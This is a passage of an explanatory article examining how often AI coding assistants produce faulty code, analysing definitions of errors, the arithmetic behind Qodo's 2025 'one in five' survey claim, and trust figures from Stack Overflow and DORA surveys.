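# How often AI code suggestions are wrong: developer surveys, personal impressions and measured error rates

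## What counts as an error in an AI code suggestion

AI coding assistants write or change code for software developers, either as they type or on request. Qodo, a company that sells code-review software, reported in its survey *2025 State of AI Code Quality* (2025) that a quarter of developers estimated that one in five AI suggestions contains factual errors or misleading code. In a Hacker News thread about the results, also titled *2025 State of AI Code Quality* (2025), one developer estimated that "more like 10%" of ChatGPT's code has clear errors, but wondered whether they were just missing the subtle bugs.

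Whether the two figures conflict depends on what each person counted as a suggestion and as a mistake, and on how many of the mistakes they noticed.

### How a change reaches the shared code

A program is text that developers write in a programming language such as Python or Java. It consists mostly of functions, which are named pieces of code that take input and return a result. Developers also use libraries, which are collections of functions written by other people. The full text of a product, called its code base, may run to millions of lines shared by many people, so teams tend not to let anyone change it directly.

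A developer works on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to the shared code. In code review, colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for corrections. Meanwhile, computers run automated checks. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists tests, code scanning and builds (which turn the code into a program a computer can run). Somebody then merges the pull request, and the changes become part of the product. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that some projects disable the merge button until at least one colleague has approved the changes and the required checks have passed.

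A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test for a function that adds 20% tax might feed in 100 and check that 120 comes out. Code that passes the whole suite has given the right answer for every input tested, but it may still give wrong answers for inputs nobody thought to try.

### Completions, chat answers and agents

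By 2026, the word "suggestion" had come to cover outputs of very different sizes. The smallest is the line completion. As a developer types, Copilot, the assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, proposes the rest of the line, a new block, or an edit elsewhere in the code. According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, developers can accept all or part of a suggestion, dismiss it or keep typing, and nothing enters the file unless they explicitly accept it.

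The developer is at least looking when the error appears. But typing past a suggestion doesn't show whether it was wrong or just unwanted. If the developer keeps the first half of a suggestion and deletes the second half because it was wrong, a tally could count this as one faulty suggestion, half of one, or an accepted one.

Errors in chat answers are harder to count because the answers are longer and mix code with explanations and step-by-step guidance. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat warns that the explanations may be inaccurate too. An answer can therefore contain correct code and a false explanation of how it works, and a developer who copies only the code gets nothing faulty. Follow-up questions make counting harder still. If the code in the first answer crashes, the developer pastes in the error message and the second answer works, the exchange could count as one bad suggestion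 out of two or as one successful conversation.

An agent is an AI model with tools for editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which repeats until the task is complete. To fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the test suite, read the error output, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the developer of a small feature checks the result by hand after the agent has edited the code and run the tests.

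An agent that runs tests can fix some errors before the developer sees them. If the first draft calls a library function that does not exist, a completion shows the developer that call, while an agent with a decent test suite hits the crash and rewrites the line, so the developer may see only the repaired version. The errors that survive should disproportionately be ones the tests do not check for. A developer who moves from completions to agents could therefore see fewer errors but have a harder time finding those that remain.

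How much of the agent's work the developer sees also depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit. In "accept edits" mode, it edits files without asking. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. The same work might reach one developer as dozens of edits to approve and another as a single finished change.

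Copilot's cloud agent works in the background in its own temporary environment, where it can run tests and style checkers, and it opens exactly one pull request per task, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. It also scans its new code for security faults and tries to fix them before the code goes any further, according to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot agents. That document uses "code suggestion" in a different sense, to mean a change that Copilot proposes while reviewing a pull request. GitHub classes completions and chat as assistive features, which people use as they work, and agents as features that can run without direct supervision, though a person typically still has to approve merging a pull request.

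An error rate is the number of faulty items divided by the total number of items, so it depends on what counts as one item. If an assistant suggests twenty short pieces of code one at a time and two are faulty, the error rate is 10% per suggestion. If an agent bundles the same code into one pull request, the error rate is 100% per pull request.

### Kinds of fault

"Error" has no settled meaning, even in software engineering reference texts. The glossary of the engineering body IEEE, which the climate-software project ESMF reprints, defines an error as the difference between the value a program computes and the correct value, and a fault as an incorrect step in the program. The software-testing text *1.2.3 Errors, Defects, and Failures* defines an error as a person's mistake, which may put a defect into the code. The defect may then cause a failure when the code runs. Both sources distinguish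 a flaw in the code from a visible failure. Some defects cause a failure only with very specific inputs, so the failure happens rarely or never.

Six narrower terms are more useful than "error".

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A false statement about the world of code; often called a hallucination | The code calls `add_days` on a standard Python date, which has no such function |
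| Misleading code | Code that appears to do what the developer asked but does something else | A function named `remove_duplicates` deletes both copies of a repeated entry |
| Bug | A fault that makes a program behave wrongly for some input or condition | A shop adds the discount to the price |
| Subtle bug | A bug in code that runs and looks right, and that shows only for unusual inputs or to someone who knows an unstated requirement | A booking form works until a customer picks 29 February |
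| Vulnerability | A fault that an attacker could exploit | A login form pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command |
| Scanner finding | A warning from a program that inspects code without running it | "This parameter is never used" |

These kinds of error overlap, and people define them differently. GitHub defines a hallucination as plausible-sounding output that is factually incorrect, unsupported by the context or entirely made up, which covers more than false statements about code. In the Hacker News thread, another developer described AI-written code that would not compile (could not be translated into a runnable program) and asked whether that counts as a hallucination. It probably does if the cause is an invented function, but a missing bracket is clearly a mistake without being a false claim. How easy a mistake is to notice also depends on the programming language.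 The same developer pointed out that Python does far less checking in advance, so similar code would run and then break in some odd case that customers discover.

Misleading code is harder to catch than an invented function because it can run without crashing. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reprints a function by Codex, an early OpenAI code model, that should count the fewest changes needed to turn a list of numbers into an alternating one. Given 3, 1, 3, 1, which already alternates, it returns 2 instead of 0. The code runs without an error message and has the outline of a standard technique for such problems. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026) notes that logic mistakes of this sort are among the easiest to overlook in review because they look like reasonable code until the reviewer walks through them.

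Some output is annoying without being wrong. The developer who said 10% separated errors from "noise", such as superfluous comments or a whole file of code in reply to a request for one function. Qodo notes that developers rewrite or reject technically correct code when it ignores their team's patterns or naming conventions. None of this is a bug, but someone answering a quick question about how often the AI gets things wrong may well count it.

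Researchers also differ in what they count as an error. Gao and colleagues count hard-to-read or poorly styled code as a kind of bug, but they leave out studies that focus mainly on security because other reviews cover those. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, treat correctness, security, maintainability and complexity as separate outcomes, and the studies they review differ in which of these they measure and how.

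### One function, several verdicts

In another example from Gao and colleagues, whether the code counts as wrong depends on the definition of an error. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote a short Python function that checks a dictionary, which is a collection of entries each stored under a key. The function should return "true" if every key is lower-case text or every key is upper-case text, and "false" otherwise. It works when all the keys are text, but it crashes if it reaches a key that is a number, because it applies a text-only operation to that number.

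A developer whose keys are always text will find that the function works and will never see the bug. A researcher whose test suite includes a number among the keys will mark the same function as wrong. The function contains no obvious factual error, since the operation it calls does exist for text. It is not much of a vulnerability either, unless strangers can supply the dictionary, in which case a crash they can trigger at will could count as one. Pylint, a widely used scanner for Python, would instead warn that the function's input is named `dict`, which masks a built-in Python feature of the same name. That warning is accurate, but the naming is harmless here and unrelated to the bug.

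Correct code can also be counted as faulty. Gao and colleagues reprint a function by ChatGPT that accepts a maximum length, `maxSize`, and never uses it, which they class as a quality fault. Judging by the names in the code, the function should find how often the most frequent stretch of text occurs, among stretches between a minimum and a maximum length and with a limited number of distinct letters. Any longer stretch contains one of the minimum length that occurs at least as often and has no more distinct letters, so checking the minimum length is enough. On that reading the function is correct and rather clever, but an audit that counts scanner findings would still record a fault.

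A third case is a matter of taste. A Java function swaps two entries in a list without handling positions that don't exist, and the review counts this as a bug. Java already stops with an error message in that situation, before the function changes anything. Many programmers would consider that enough, but others would call the suggestion incomplete, particularly if a crash at that point would stop something important from running.

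### From a mistake to a survey answer

Even with one agreed definition of an error, a mistake is reflected in a survey answer only after several steps. First the model has to make it. Then the tool has to show it to the developer, which an agent that repairs its own draft may never do. The developer has to notice it, and the share of faulty items that a reviewer notices is called the detection rate. Weeks or months later, the developer has to remember the mistake and roughly how many suggestions were fine, since the question asks for a proportion. Finally, the developer turns that impression into a number or ticks an option on a form. This answer from memory about how often suggestions are wrong is called a self-estimate.

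A developer's own estimate of how often AI suggestions are wrong can be too low or too high. It can miss escaped bugs, which pass review and enter the shared code. Such a bug may surface much later as a customer's complaint, when nobody connects it with the accepted suggestion that introduced it. The estimate can also include errors that never existed, because a reviewer may reject sound code, usually after misreading it. Developers may also remember a few infuriating failures better than a hundred dull successes.

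Each kind of evidence examines a different stage of the process. Researchers who run generated code against a test suite examine the first stage. They can find mistakes that developers may never have encountered, but only those that the chosen inputs expose. Scanning the code also doesn't rely on developers noticing mistakes, but a person still has to sort the warnings into bugs, vulnerabilities and matters of style. To study whether people notice errors, experimenters give reviewers code in which the experimenters already know where the faults are. Surveys record what developers report at the end of the process. Audits of shared code bases find errors that reviewers let through, as well as errors in code that no one reviewed.

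## The survey behind "one in five suggestions"

Qodo reports that a quarter of the developers surveyed, about 152 of 609, estimated that "1 in 5 AI-generated suggestions contain factual errors or misleading code". The 20% figure is those developers' own estimate of the share of suggestions with such problems. Some readers on Hacker News mistook the 25%, which is the share of developers who gave that estimate, for the error rate.

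The claim leaves out what the other 457 developers answered. A chart three pages later in the report shows that not all of them see fewer errors than the quarter cited in the claim.

### What the other developers answered

Qodo's chart groups respondents by their answers to two questions. The first is how often, by their own estimate, AI produces "incorrect or misleading code", divided at 20%. The second is how comfortable they are shipping AI code (releasing it to users) without human review, with "very confident" separated from all other answers. Qodo labels the web version of the chart "n=609", so the percentages refer to the whole sample. Only one set of respondent counts fits these percentages, and it is given here in brackets with the totals.

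| Estimated share of faulty suggestions | Very confident shipping without review | Any other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 3.8% (23) | 11.8% (72) | 15.6% (95) |
| 20% or more | 8.0% (49) | 76.4% (465) | 84.4% (514) |
| Total | 11.8% (72) | 88.2% (537) | 100% (609) |

About 84% of the developers put the rate at 20% or more, and about 16% put it lower. The Hacker News commenter who guessed 10% for ChatGPT would have been among the 16%.

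The chart shows that 84% of the sample answered "at least one in five", so the 25% in the headline can't be that whole group. They more likely picked one particular answer, such as "about 20%" or "20–40%". If so, another 59% of the sample picked something higher, and the headline somewhat understates what developers told Qodo.

How much higher depends on the answer options, which Qodo doesn't list for this question. It does list them for a question about how much of a developer's code AI generates or influences, with bands including "less than 20%", "20–40%" and "more than 80%". Qodo's text summarizes those answers as 65% of developers saying "at least a quarter", although no band starts at 25% and the bands from 20% upwards add up to 67%. The question about errors may have used the same bands, which is a guess, but the report doesn't rule it out. If it did use them, "1 in 5" could be loose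 wording for 20–40%, and 59% of developers would have answered 40% or more.

### A lower limit for the average

The chart doesn't give the average self-estimate, but it does set a minimum. Suppose that all 514 developers in the "20% or more" row answered exactly 20%, the lowest answer that would put them there, and that the other 95 all answered 0%. The average would then be

(514 × 20% + 95 × 0%) / 609 = 0.844 × 20% ≈ 17%.

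Any other answers that fit the chart give a higher average. The median, the middle answer when all 609 are sorted, must be at least 20%.

The chart gives no useful upper limit on the average answer, because developers who answered 20% and 70% are counted in the same row. If everyone in that row had answered 100% and everyone else just under 20%, the average would be about 87%.

Even the minimum average depends on how Qodo counted responses. The base of 609 appears to include the 43 respondents (about 7%) who said they never use AI coding tools, but excluding them makes little difference. If all 43 were in the "20% or more" row, removing them leaves 471 of 566 users, or 83%, and the minimum is still about 17%. Skipped questions could matter more, because if Qodo counted people who gave no answer as "20% or more", both the 84% figure and the minimum are too high.

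The average also gives every developer's estimate equal weight, whether they use the tools daily (60% of the sample) or rarely (11%). Daily users see far more suggestions. If a smaller share of those suggestions are wrong, perhaps because daily users have learned what to ask for, the error rate across all suggestions would be lower than the average estimate, even if every estimate were accurate.

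### Confidence and skipped reviews

Qodo also uses this chart in its summary to report that developers who see hallucinations less than 20% of the time are 2.5 times as likely as other developers to "merge code without reviewing it" (24% against 9%). Both percentages follow from the table, since 3.8 is 24% of 15.6 and 8.0 is a little over 9% of 84.4.

However, the chart is about confidence. In the body of the report, Qodo describes the same 24% and 9% as developers who are "very confident" in shipping AI code, which is different from merging it unreviewed. Code that a developer feels sure of can still be reviewed, if only because the project requires a colleague's approval before merging. Qodo suggests that the 8.0% who are very confident despite frequent errors may "review everything manually", yet the summary describes those same people as the 9% who merge without reviewing.

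The 24% is 23 people out of 95, not a quarter of everyone surveyed. One commenter in the Hacker News thread thought it meant that a quarter of the programmers surveyed merge code without reviewing it, and called that terrifying. In the whole sample, 72 people were very confident, but Qodo doesn't say how many of them skip reviews.

Qodo labels everybody else in the chart "low confidence", which is also doubtful. Its press release for the survey, *Despite 78% Claiming Productivity Gains, Two in Three Developers Say AI Misses* (2025), reports that 60.2% of junior developers and 25.8% of senior ones are confident about shipping AI code without review. Qodo describes the seniors as the most cautious, so at least a quarter of the sample must have been confident by that measure, over twice the 11.8% whom the chart counts as confident. Presumably the press release also counts people who were "somewhat"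 confident. If so, the 76.4% whom Qodo places in a "red zone" of frequent hallucinations and low confidence probably include some who trust the code fairly well.

The press release also gives 76% as the share of developers who don't fully trust AI code. According to the chart, 88% were less than very confident, and the 76% includes only those who also reported frequent errors.

### Frequent errors and better code

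About 59% of these developers still said AI had improved their overall code quality (24.3% significantly and 34.5% somewhat), while 20% saw no impact and 21% saw some degradation.

Many of the developers who reported better quality must also have seen frequent errors. Of those surveyed, 59% reported better quality and 84% reported an error rate of 20% or more. If everyone answered both questions, at least 43% of the sample (59 + 84 − 100), or some 260 people, reported both.

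They may well have meant both answers. The question about errors covers everything the tool suggests, while the question about quality covers the code developers have after discarding or fixing the bad suggestions. For example, a developer might get ten suggestions, two of them wrong. She deletes one and fixes the other, and three of the eight good ones are tests she would never have written herself. The tool's error rate is 20%, but her code is better tested than it would have been without the tool.

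Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial in which developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, with AI allowed for only some tasks. When they used Cursor, an AI code editor, they accepted less than 44% of the code it generated. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Yet the finished pull requests looked no worse to the researchers than those written without AI. Developers spent somewhat longer on fixes after review when AI was allowed, but the difference was small enough to be chance. These developers were experienced and their projects had high standards, so less careful developers might let more errors through. The 44% is not an accuracy rate either, since people also reject code that works.

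The two questions also involve different comparisons. To say that AI improved your code, you have to compare it with your earlier code, which had bugs too. A developer whose own first drafts are wrong a quarter of the time could see one in five as an improvement. "Quality" can also include readability, documentation and consistent style, which may all improve even if the logic doesn't.

Google's much larger DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals found a similar mix of views. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 59% said AI had a positive influence on code quality, while 30% trusted it only a little or not at all. Trust doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, but this mix of views is evidently not limited to Qodo's respondents.

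Both answers are impressions, so they don't show that the code improved. A developer who overlooks subtle bugs could underestimate the error rate and overrate the finished code.

### What Qodo left out

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, lists what researchers should disclose with their results. The list below is from AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Qodo's report came out a year before this version, so the list is a checklist here and not a set of rules that Qodo broke.

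| What AAPOR asks for | What Qodo published about the 2025 survey |
|---|---|
| Exact wording and answer options | Given for five questions, but not for the one about errors |
| Population studied | Developers in ten industries, at companies of various sizes |
| How researchers found and recruited people | Nothing |
| Payment or other incentives | Nothing |
| Dates | "Early 2025" |
| Weighting (adjustments to make the sample resemble the population) | Nothing |
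| Limitations | Nothing |

The missing wording is a serious gap because Qodo describes the errors in three ways: "factual errors or misleading code" in the main claim, "incorrect or misleading code" in the explanation of the chart, and "factual or functional errors" in the Q&A at the end of the web version. The booking form that fails on 29 February has a functional error but hardly a factual one. The report doesn't show which of these phrases, if any, the respondents saw.

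Qodo hasn't published the full distribution of answers either, so readers have only the 25% and the split at 20%. One commenter in the Hacker News thread noted that a survey limited to Qodo's own customers would have a massive selection bias. The direction of that bias is hard to guess. People may look for code-review software because AI errors bother them, which would push the estimates up. But developers who gave up on AI tools after too many mistakes are unlikely to be customers, and their absence would push the estimates down. Qodo disclosed more the following year, when *The AI Coding Paradox* (2026) named the polling company, the number and country of the respondents, and the exact dates.

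Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Among developers who see few hallucinations, the share who are very confident is 24% in most of the report but 17% in its last part. Qodo also writes there that these developers are more likely to report better code, at 44% against "35% overall", but the overall figure earlier in the report is 59%. If 59% is the right comparison, they were less likely than average to report an improvement, which is the opposite of Qodo's conclusion. Perhaps the 35% comes from a narrower measure, but Qodo doesn't explain it.

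The press release also differs from the report. In the press release, 60% of developers saw better quality and 18% saw worse, while the report's figures are 59% and 21%. The share of senior developers who saw improvements is 68.2% in the press release and 60% in the report. These discrepancies suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully, though the split at 20% is the same wherever it appears.

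### The margin of error

Suppose Qodo had drawn its 609 developers at random from all developers. The standard formula, which AAPOR (2016) gives in its guidance on precision, would then put the margin of error for the 25% at

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 609) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points either way. About 95 in 100 samples of that kind would come within 3.4 points of the true share. The margin for the 84% would be slightly smaller, at 2.9 points. The 24% rests on only 95 people, so its margin would be nearly 9 points, though even then the gap between 24% and 9% would be larger than chance would easily produce.

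These margins cover only random sampling error. AAPOR warns that the formula usually gives too small a figure, because real surveys rarely meet its conditions, and that it doesn't account for people the survey never reached or who declined to answer. If the 609 were volunteers, they weren't a random sample at all. In slides for AAPOR's 2026 conference, Langer (2026) quotes the association as calling a margin of sampling error for such a sample "misleading". AAPOR's current code allows a measure of precision for volunteer samples only if the researchers explain and check the statistical model behind it, and Qodo didn't claim any such measure.

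The 3.4-point margin of error measures uncertainty about what share of developers would say "one in five", not about whether one in five suggestions is actually wrong. With 60,900 respondents, the margin would shrink to about a third of a point, but if developers in general miss half the bugs, all their estimates could still be far too low.

### Qodo's interest and what the survey supports

Qodo sells software for reviewing, testing and writing code, and had raised $50 million from investors by June 2025. It benefits if developers use AI heavily and if they worry about the results. Its report encourages both, claiming that nearly everyone uses the tools, that few people trust them, and that the remedy is automated review that takes the whole code base into account, which Qodo offers. Boxes headed "Qodo product insight" appear throughout. *The State of AI Code Quality* (Friedman, 2025), a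 later conference talk by Qodo's chief executive, presented some of the same figures and ended with a demonstration of the company's product.

Qodo's commercial interest is clearest in how it interprets its results. Among developers who reported considerable productivity gains, 81% of those using AI review also reported better code, compared with 55% of those without it. Qodo calls review "the catalyst" for the improvement. But teams that adopt review tools may already have cared more about quality, and a one-time survey can't separate the two explanations.

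This kind of interest is not evidence that the answers are false. The one-in-five claim is also milder than the chart it is based on, and a company trying to frighten its customers would probably have chosen a stronger claim.

Unless skipped questions distort the survey's chart, most of the 609 people surveyed thought that at least one suggestion in five was faulty, and many felt that their code had improved anyway. Developers who reported fewer errors were more often very confident about shipping AI code, although three quarters of that group were not very confident. The results are consistent with a typical estimate of either 20% or 50%, and the survey contains no code against which to check either figure.

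## How other developer surveys ask about errors and trust

Qodo's 2025 survey asked developers what share of AI suggestions are wrong. Other large surveys ask how much developers trust AI tools, what annoys them about the tools, or whether AI code has caused trouble at work.

Only a question about the share of faulty suggestions yields an error rate. Suppose a developer sees 100 suggestions a week and five are wrong. If a survey asks what percentage are wrong, she says 5%. If it asks about trust, she picks "somewhat distrust" because she can't tell in advance which five will be wrong. If it lists frustrations, she ticks the one about code that is almost right. If it asks about incidents, she reports the suggestion that took the company's website down last spring. A survey of people like her would find that 5% of suggestions are wrong and that 100% of respondents report distrust, frustration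 and an incident.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest survey compared here. Its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) covered trust and frustrations, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked about trust in a new way. Google's DORA research programme also asks about trust, and its *Survey Questions* (2025) gives the wording. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, a poll that the company Censuswide ran for it in March 2026, asked about confidence and incidents.

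| Survey | Kind of question | Who answered | Sponsor's business | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qodo, 2025 | Error percentage | 609 developers, recruitment not disclosed | Code-review software | 84% put the error rate at 20% or more |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Trust in accuracy; frustrations | 49,009 people, mostly reached through its own site and emails | Programmers' answers, which it also licenses as data for AI | 33% trust, 46% distrust; 66% frustrated by "almost right" answers |
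| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Conditions for trust | 30,903 people, of whom 14,304 answered this question | As above | 87% have some trust |
| DORA, 2025 | Trust in quality | Nearly 5,000 technology professionals | Google, which sells AI coding tools | 30% trust AI a little or not at all |
| Qodo, 2026 | Confidence; incidents | Censuswide's respondents | Code-review software | 94% confident; 89% report an incident |

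### Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025

In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools (3.1% highly and 29.6% somewhat), while 46% distrusted it (26.1% somewhat and 19.6% highly). The remaining 22% or so presumably chose a neutral answer.

Developers' trust in a tool depends on how much harm its errors do and how easy they are to spot and fix, as well as how often they occur. A developer who works on bank payments might distrust a tool that is right 95% of the time, because its errors could be expensive and hard to spot. Someone who uses AI to draw charts might trust a tool that fails half the time, since a broken chart is obvious and takes a minute to redo.

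Stack Overflow has published several different trust figures for 2025. Its senior analyst Erin Yepis gave 32% on The Stack Overflow Podcast's *Diving into the results of the 2025 Developer Survey* (2025), which is probably 32.7% rounded down. The company's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) says that trust fell to 29% from 40% in previous years. The 29% would fit the "somewhat trust" answer alone, also rounded down. The 40% seems to cover the same narrower group, since VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) puts overall trust at 42% in 2023 and 43% in 2024.

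The 2026 results page gives another figure, 31%, for trust "last year", but no combination of the published 2025 answers adds up to 31%. Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% didn't trust AI's accuracy, up from 31% "last year", so the 31% there is the share who distrusted AI in 2024. Perhaps somebody copied the number from the press release and mistook it for trust in 2025. This is only a guess, because the number could also come from a subgroup, such as professional developers.

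The fall in trust from 2024 to 2025 is easier to believe, because Yepis said that Stack Overflow had asked the same trust question each year. However, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which "redistributed responses". If that option was new, some of the fall could be people switching to the neutral answer.

The company's own numbers count against this explanation, because a new neutral option should have increased the share of respondents who neither trusted nor distrusted AI. In 2024, 43% trusted AI and 31% distrusted it, leaving 26% who did neither. In 2025, only 22% did neither, and distrust had risen by 15 points. Trust probably did fall among the people who answer this survey, but that doesn't mean the tools were making more mistakes. The share of respondents using AI rose from 62% to 79% over the same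 year, and the new users may have been more skeptical from the start.

### The new trust question in 2026

In 2026, Stack Overflow asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow. It replaced its earlier answer scale, which ran from high trust to high distrust, with a set of statements.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
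| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or doesn't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up every answer except "I do not trust it for most work tasks" and "not sure", and reported that 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". This comparison would be misleading even with the right figure for 2025, because the answer options changed. A developer who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could hold the same view in 2026, choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", and be counted in the 87%.

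Grouping the 2026 answers differently reverses the trend. Developers don't need much trust to accept code they can easily verify, or to use AI only where mistakes hardly matter. Counting only those who trust AI for "many tasks" gives 22.9%, which would be a fall of ten points from 33% in 2025. This comparison uses the same data as Stack Overflow's and is no better.

The company also combines two of the answers in its summary. It writes that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but the answer that 48% chose doesn't mention risk. A separate answer, chosen by 16.3%, covers low-risk tasks.

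In both years Stack Overflow also asked how favorably people view AI tools, with only small changes to the labels, and the responses suggest that opinion was fairly steady. The favorable share went from 59.7% to 62.0% and the unfavorable share from 20.4% to 21.5%, though "very favorable" responses rose from 22.9% to 31.6%. Trust seems unlikely to have nearly tripled while the overall balance of opinion barely moved, so most of the jump to 87% probably comes from the trust question's new answer options.

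The mix of respondents may also have changed. In 2025, about a fifth of respondents said they did not use AI tools. In 2026, only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered the trust question chose "not sure" or said they don't use AI. If non-users answered the trust question in 2025 and skipped it in 2026, the reported level of trust would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also notes that Stack Overflow reworded its question on AI use and no longer asks people whether they are developers by profession.

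### DORA's scale

DORA's 2025 survey was done in mid-2025, at about the same time as Stack Overflow's. It asked how much people had trusted "the quality of AI-generated output at work" in the previous three months. The possible answers were "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal".

Google reported that 30% of respondents chose one of the two lowest answers on DORA's trust scale. The other 70% or so trusted AI at least somewhat, more than twice the 33% in Stack Overflow's survey. The surveys differ in both their respondents and their scales. Stack Overflow's scale has two answers for distrust, while DORA's starts at no trust and has only increasing levels of trust above that. A developer with mixed feelings can answer "somewhat" on DORA's scale and be counted in the 70%, but might choose "somewhat distrust" or a neutral answer on Stack Overflow's.

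DORA has also changed its question about trust. An earlier list of DORA's *Survey Questions* covers trust in AI-generated code for development work, while the 2025 version covers trust in any AI output at work, which could include meeting notes and emails. A rise or fall in trust between the two versions might therefore have nothing to do with code.

### Frustration with code that is almost right

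Stack Overflow's 2025 survey also asked about problems with AI tools. The most common answer, at 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

Stack Overflow's blog post appears to swap these figures. In it, 45% name almost-right solutions as their "number-one frustration", and 66% spend more time fixing almost-right code. A problem cited by 45% can't rank first if another reached 66%. The press release gives 45% for debugging, and *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) also matches the results page, so the mistake is almost certainly in the blog post.

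Neither figure measures how often AI code is wrong, because the question let people tick several problems without asking how often each one came up. A developer who gets one almost-right answer a month can tick the same box as a colleague who gets ten a day.

The 66% is a share of all respondents, not just AI users, and 23.5% of respondents ticked "I don't use AI tools regularly". The share among regular users would be 86% (66 / 76.5) if none of that group also ticked "almost right", and 56% (42.5 / 76.5) if all of them did. The truth seems closer to 86%, since people who rarely use AI have less reason to complain about its answers. Only 4% of respondents said they had not encountered any problems.

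In the same survey, Stack Overflow asked people to imagine a future in which AI can do most coding tasks and say when they would still turn to another person. About 75% chose "When I don't trust AI's answers". In its press release, Stack Overflow described them as three quarters of users who "don't trust AI answers". But someone who would ask a colleague about a doubtful answer may still find most answers good.

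### Incidents at the employer

In Qodo's 2026 poll, 94% of respondents were confident in AI code, 95% said they change how closely they check code when AI is involved, and 89% reported an incident linked to AI code. If everyone answered both the confidence and incident questions, at least 83% (94 + 89 − 100) were confident in AI code and also reported an incident.

The 89% sounds alarming next to "one in five", but the item counted here is a workplace, or at least one person's knowledge of a workplace. Whether a company has ever had an incident depends heavily on how much AI code it uses. If each merged change has a probability *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in *n* changes is

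1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one in a thousand AI-written changes is harmful, a company that merges 2,200 of them has an 89% chance of at least one incident. If one in a hundred is harmful, the company reaches the same 89% after 220 changes. The survey result is compatible with both rates and many others.

The incident figure could rise even if a tool improves steadily, because companies keep adding changes and past incidents still count. Several respondents may also work for the same large company and report the same incident. Some incidents will be missing because the respondent never heard about them or nobody traced the fault to AI code. Respondents may also differ on what counts as an incident, with one thinking of a day-long outage and another of a button that stopped working for ten minutes.

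Incident figures measure harm, which the other questions leave out. A call to an invented function that crashes on the first test run adds to the error rate but never reaches a customer. An incident usually means a fault got past the developer, the tests and the reviewer.

### How the answer options move the answers

Survey researchers have known for decades that the answer options affect what people report, even about plain facts. In a German experiment reported in *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked people how many hours of television they watched a day. One group chose from answers ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from answers ranging from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second.

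Few people know exactly how much television they watch, so survey respondents look for clues, including in the list of answers. They tend to assume that the middle of the list describes ordinary people and the ends describe unusual people. Someone who thinks she watches an average amount will pick an answer near the middle, whatever the numbers there are.

Hardly anyone counts bad AI suggestions, so a survey's answer options could easily influence the error rates developers report. Suppose one survey offers "under 5%", "5–10%", "10–15%", "15–20%" and "over 20%", while another offers "under 20%", "20–40%", "40–60%", "60–80%" and "over 80%". A developer who considers her experience typical would tend to choose the middle option, which is 10–15% in the first survey and 40–60% in the second.

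The answer scale may also have affected Qodo's one-in-five result. If the error question offered bands of 20 points, as another question in the survey did, everyone with an error rate below 20% had to choose the lowest answer, which may have felt like claiming to be exceptionally lucky. Some of the 84% who put the rate at 20% or more could have given a lower answer on a different scale. The television experiment doesn't show how many, because it asked a different question of a different population.

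Vague words cause a similar problem. "Misleading", "confident", "almost right" and "somewhat" have no fixed meaning, so each respondent decides what they mean. For example, junior developers might call code "almost right" when it needs a new variable name, while senior developers might do so only when the logic fails. The two groups could then give the same answer about very different code.

Wording can also make results look contradictory. In 2025, according to Waters, 87% of Stack Overflow's respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents. In 2026, 87% had some trust in the output of AI tools or agents. A cautious developer could agree with both statements. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), which surveyed German software engineers, avoids comparing its results directly with Stack Overflow's, partly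 because the questions differed. Stack Overflow's respondents had strong concerns about security and privacy when using agents, but the German results suggested otherwise. The researchers attributed the difference to either the question's framing or the choice of respondents.

### Who chooses to answer

Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own website, blog, emails and social media posts. The company acknowledges in the notes to *How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?* (2025) that highly engaged users were more likely to notice the invitations. A larger sample doesn't correct this self-selection.

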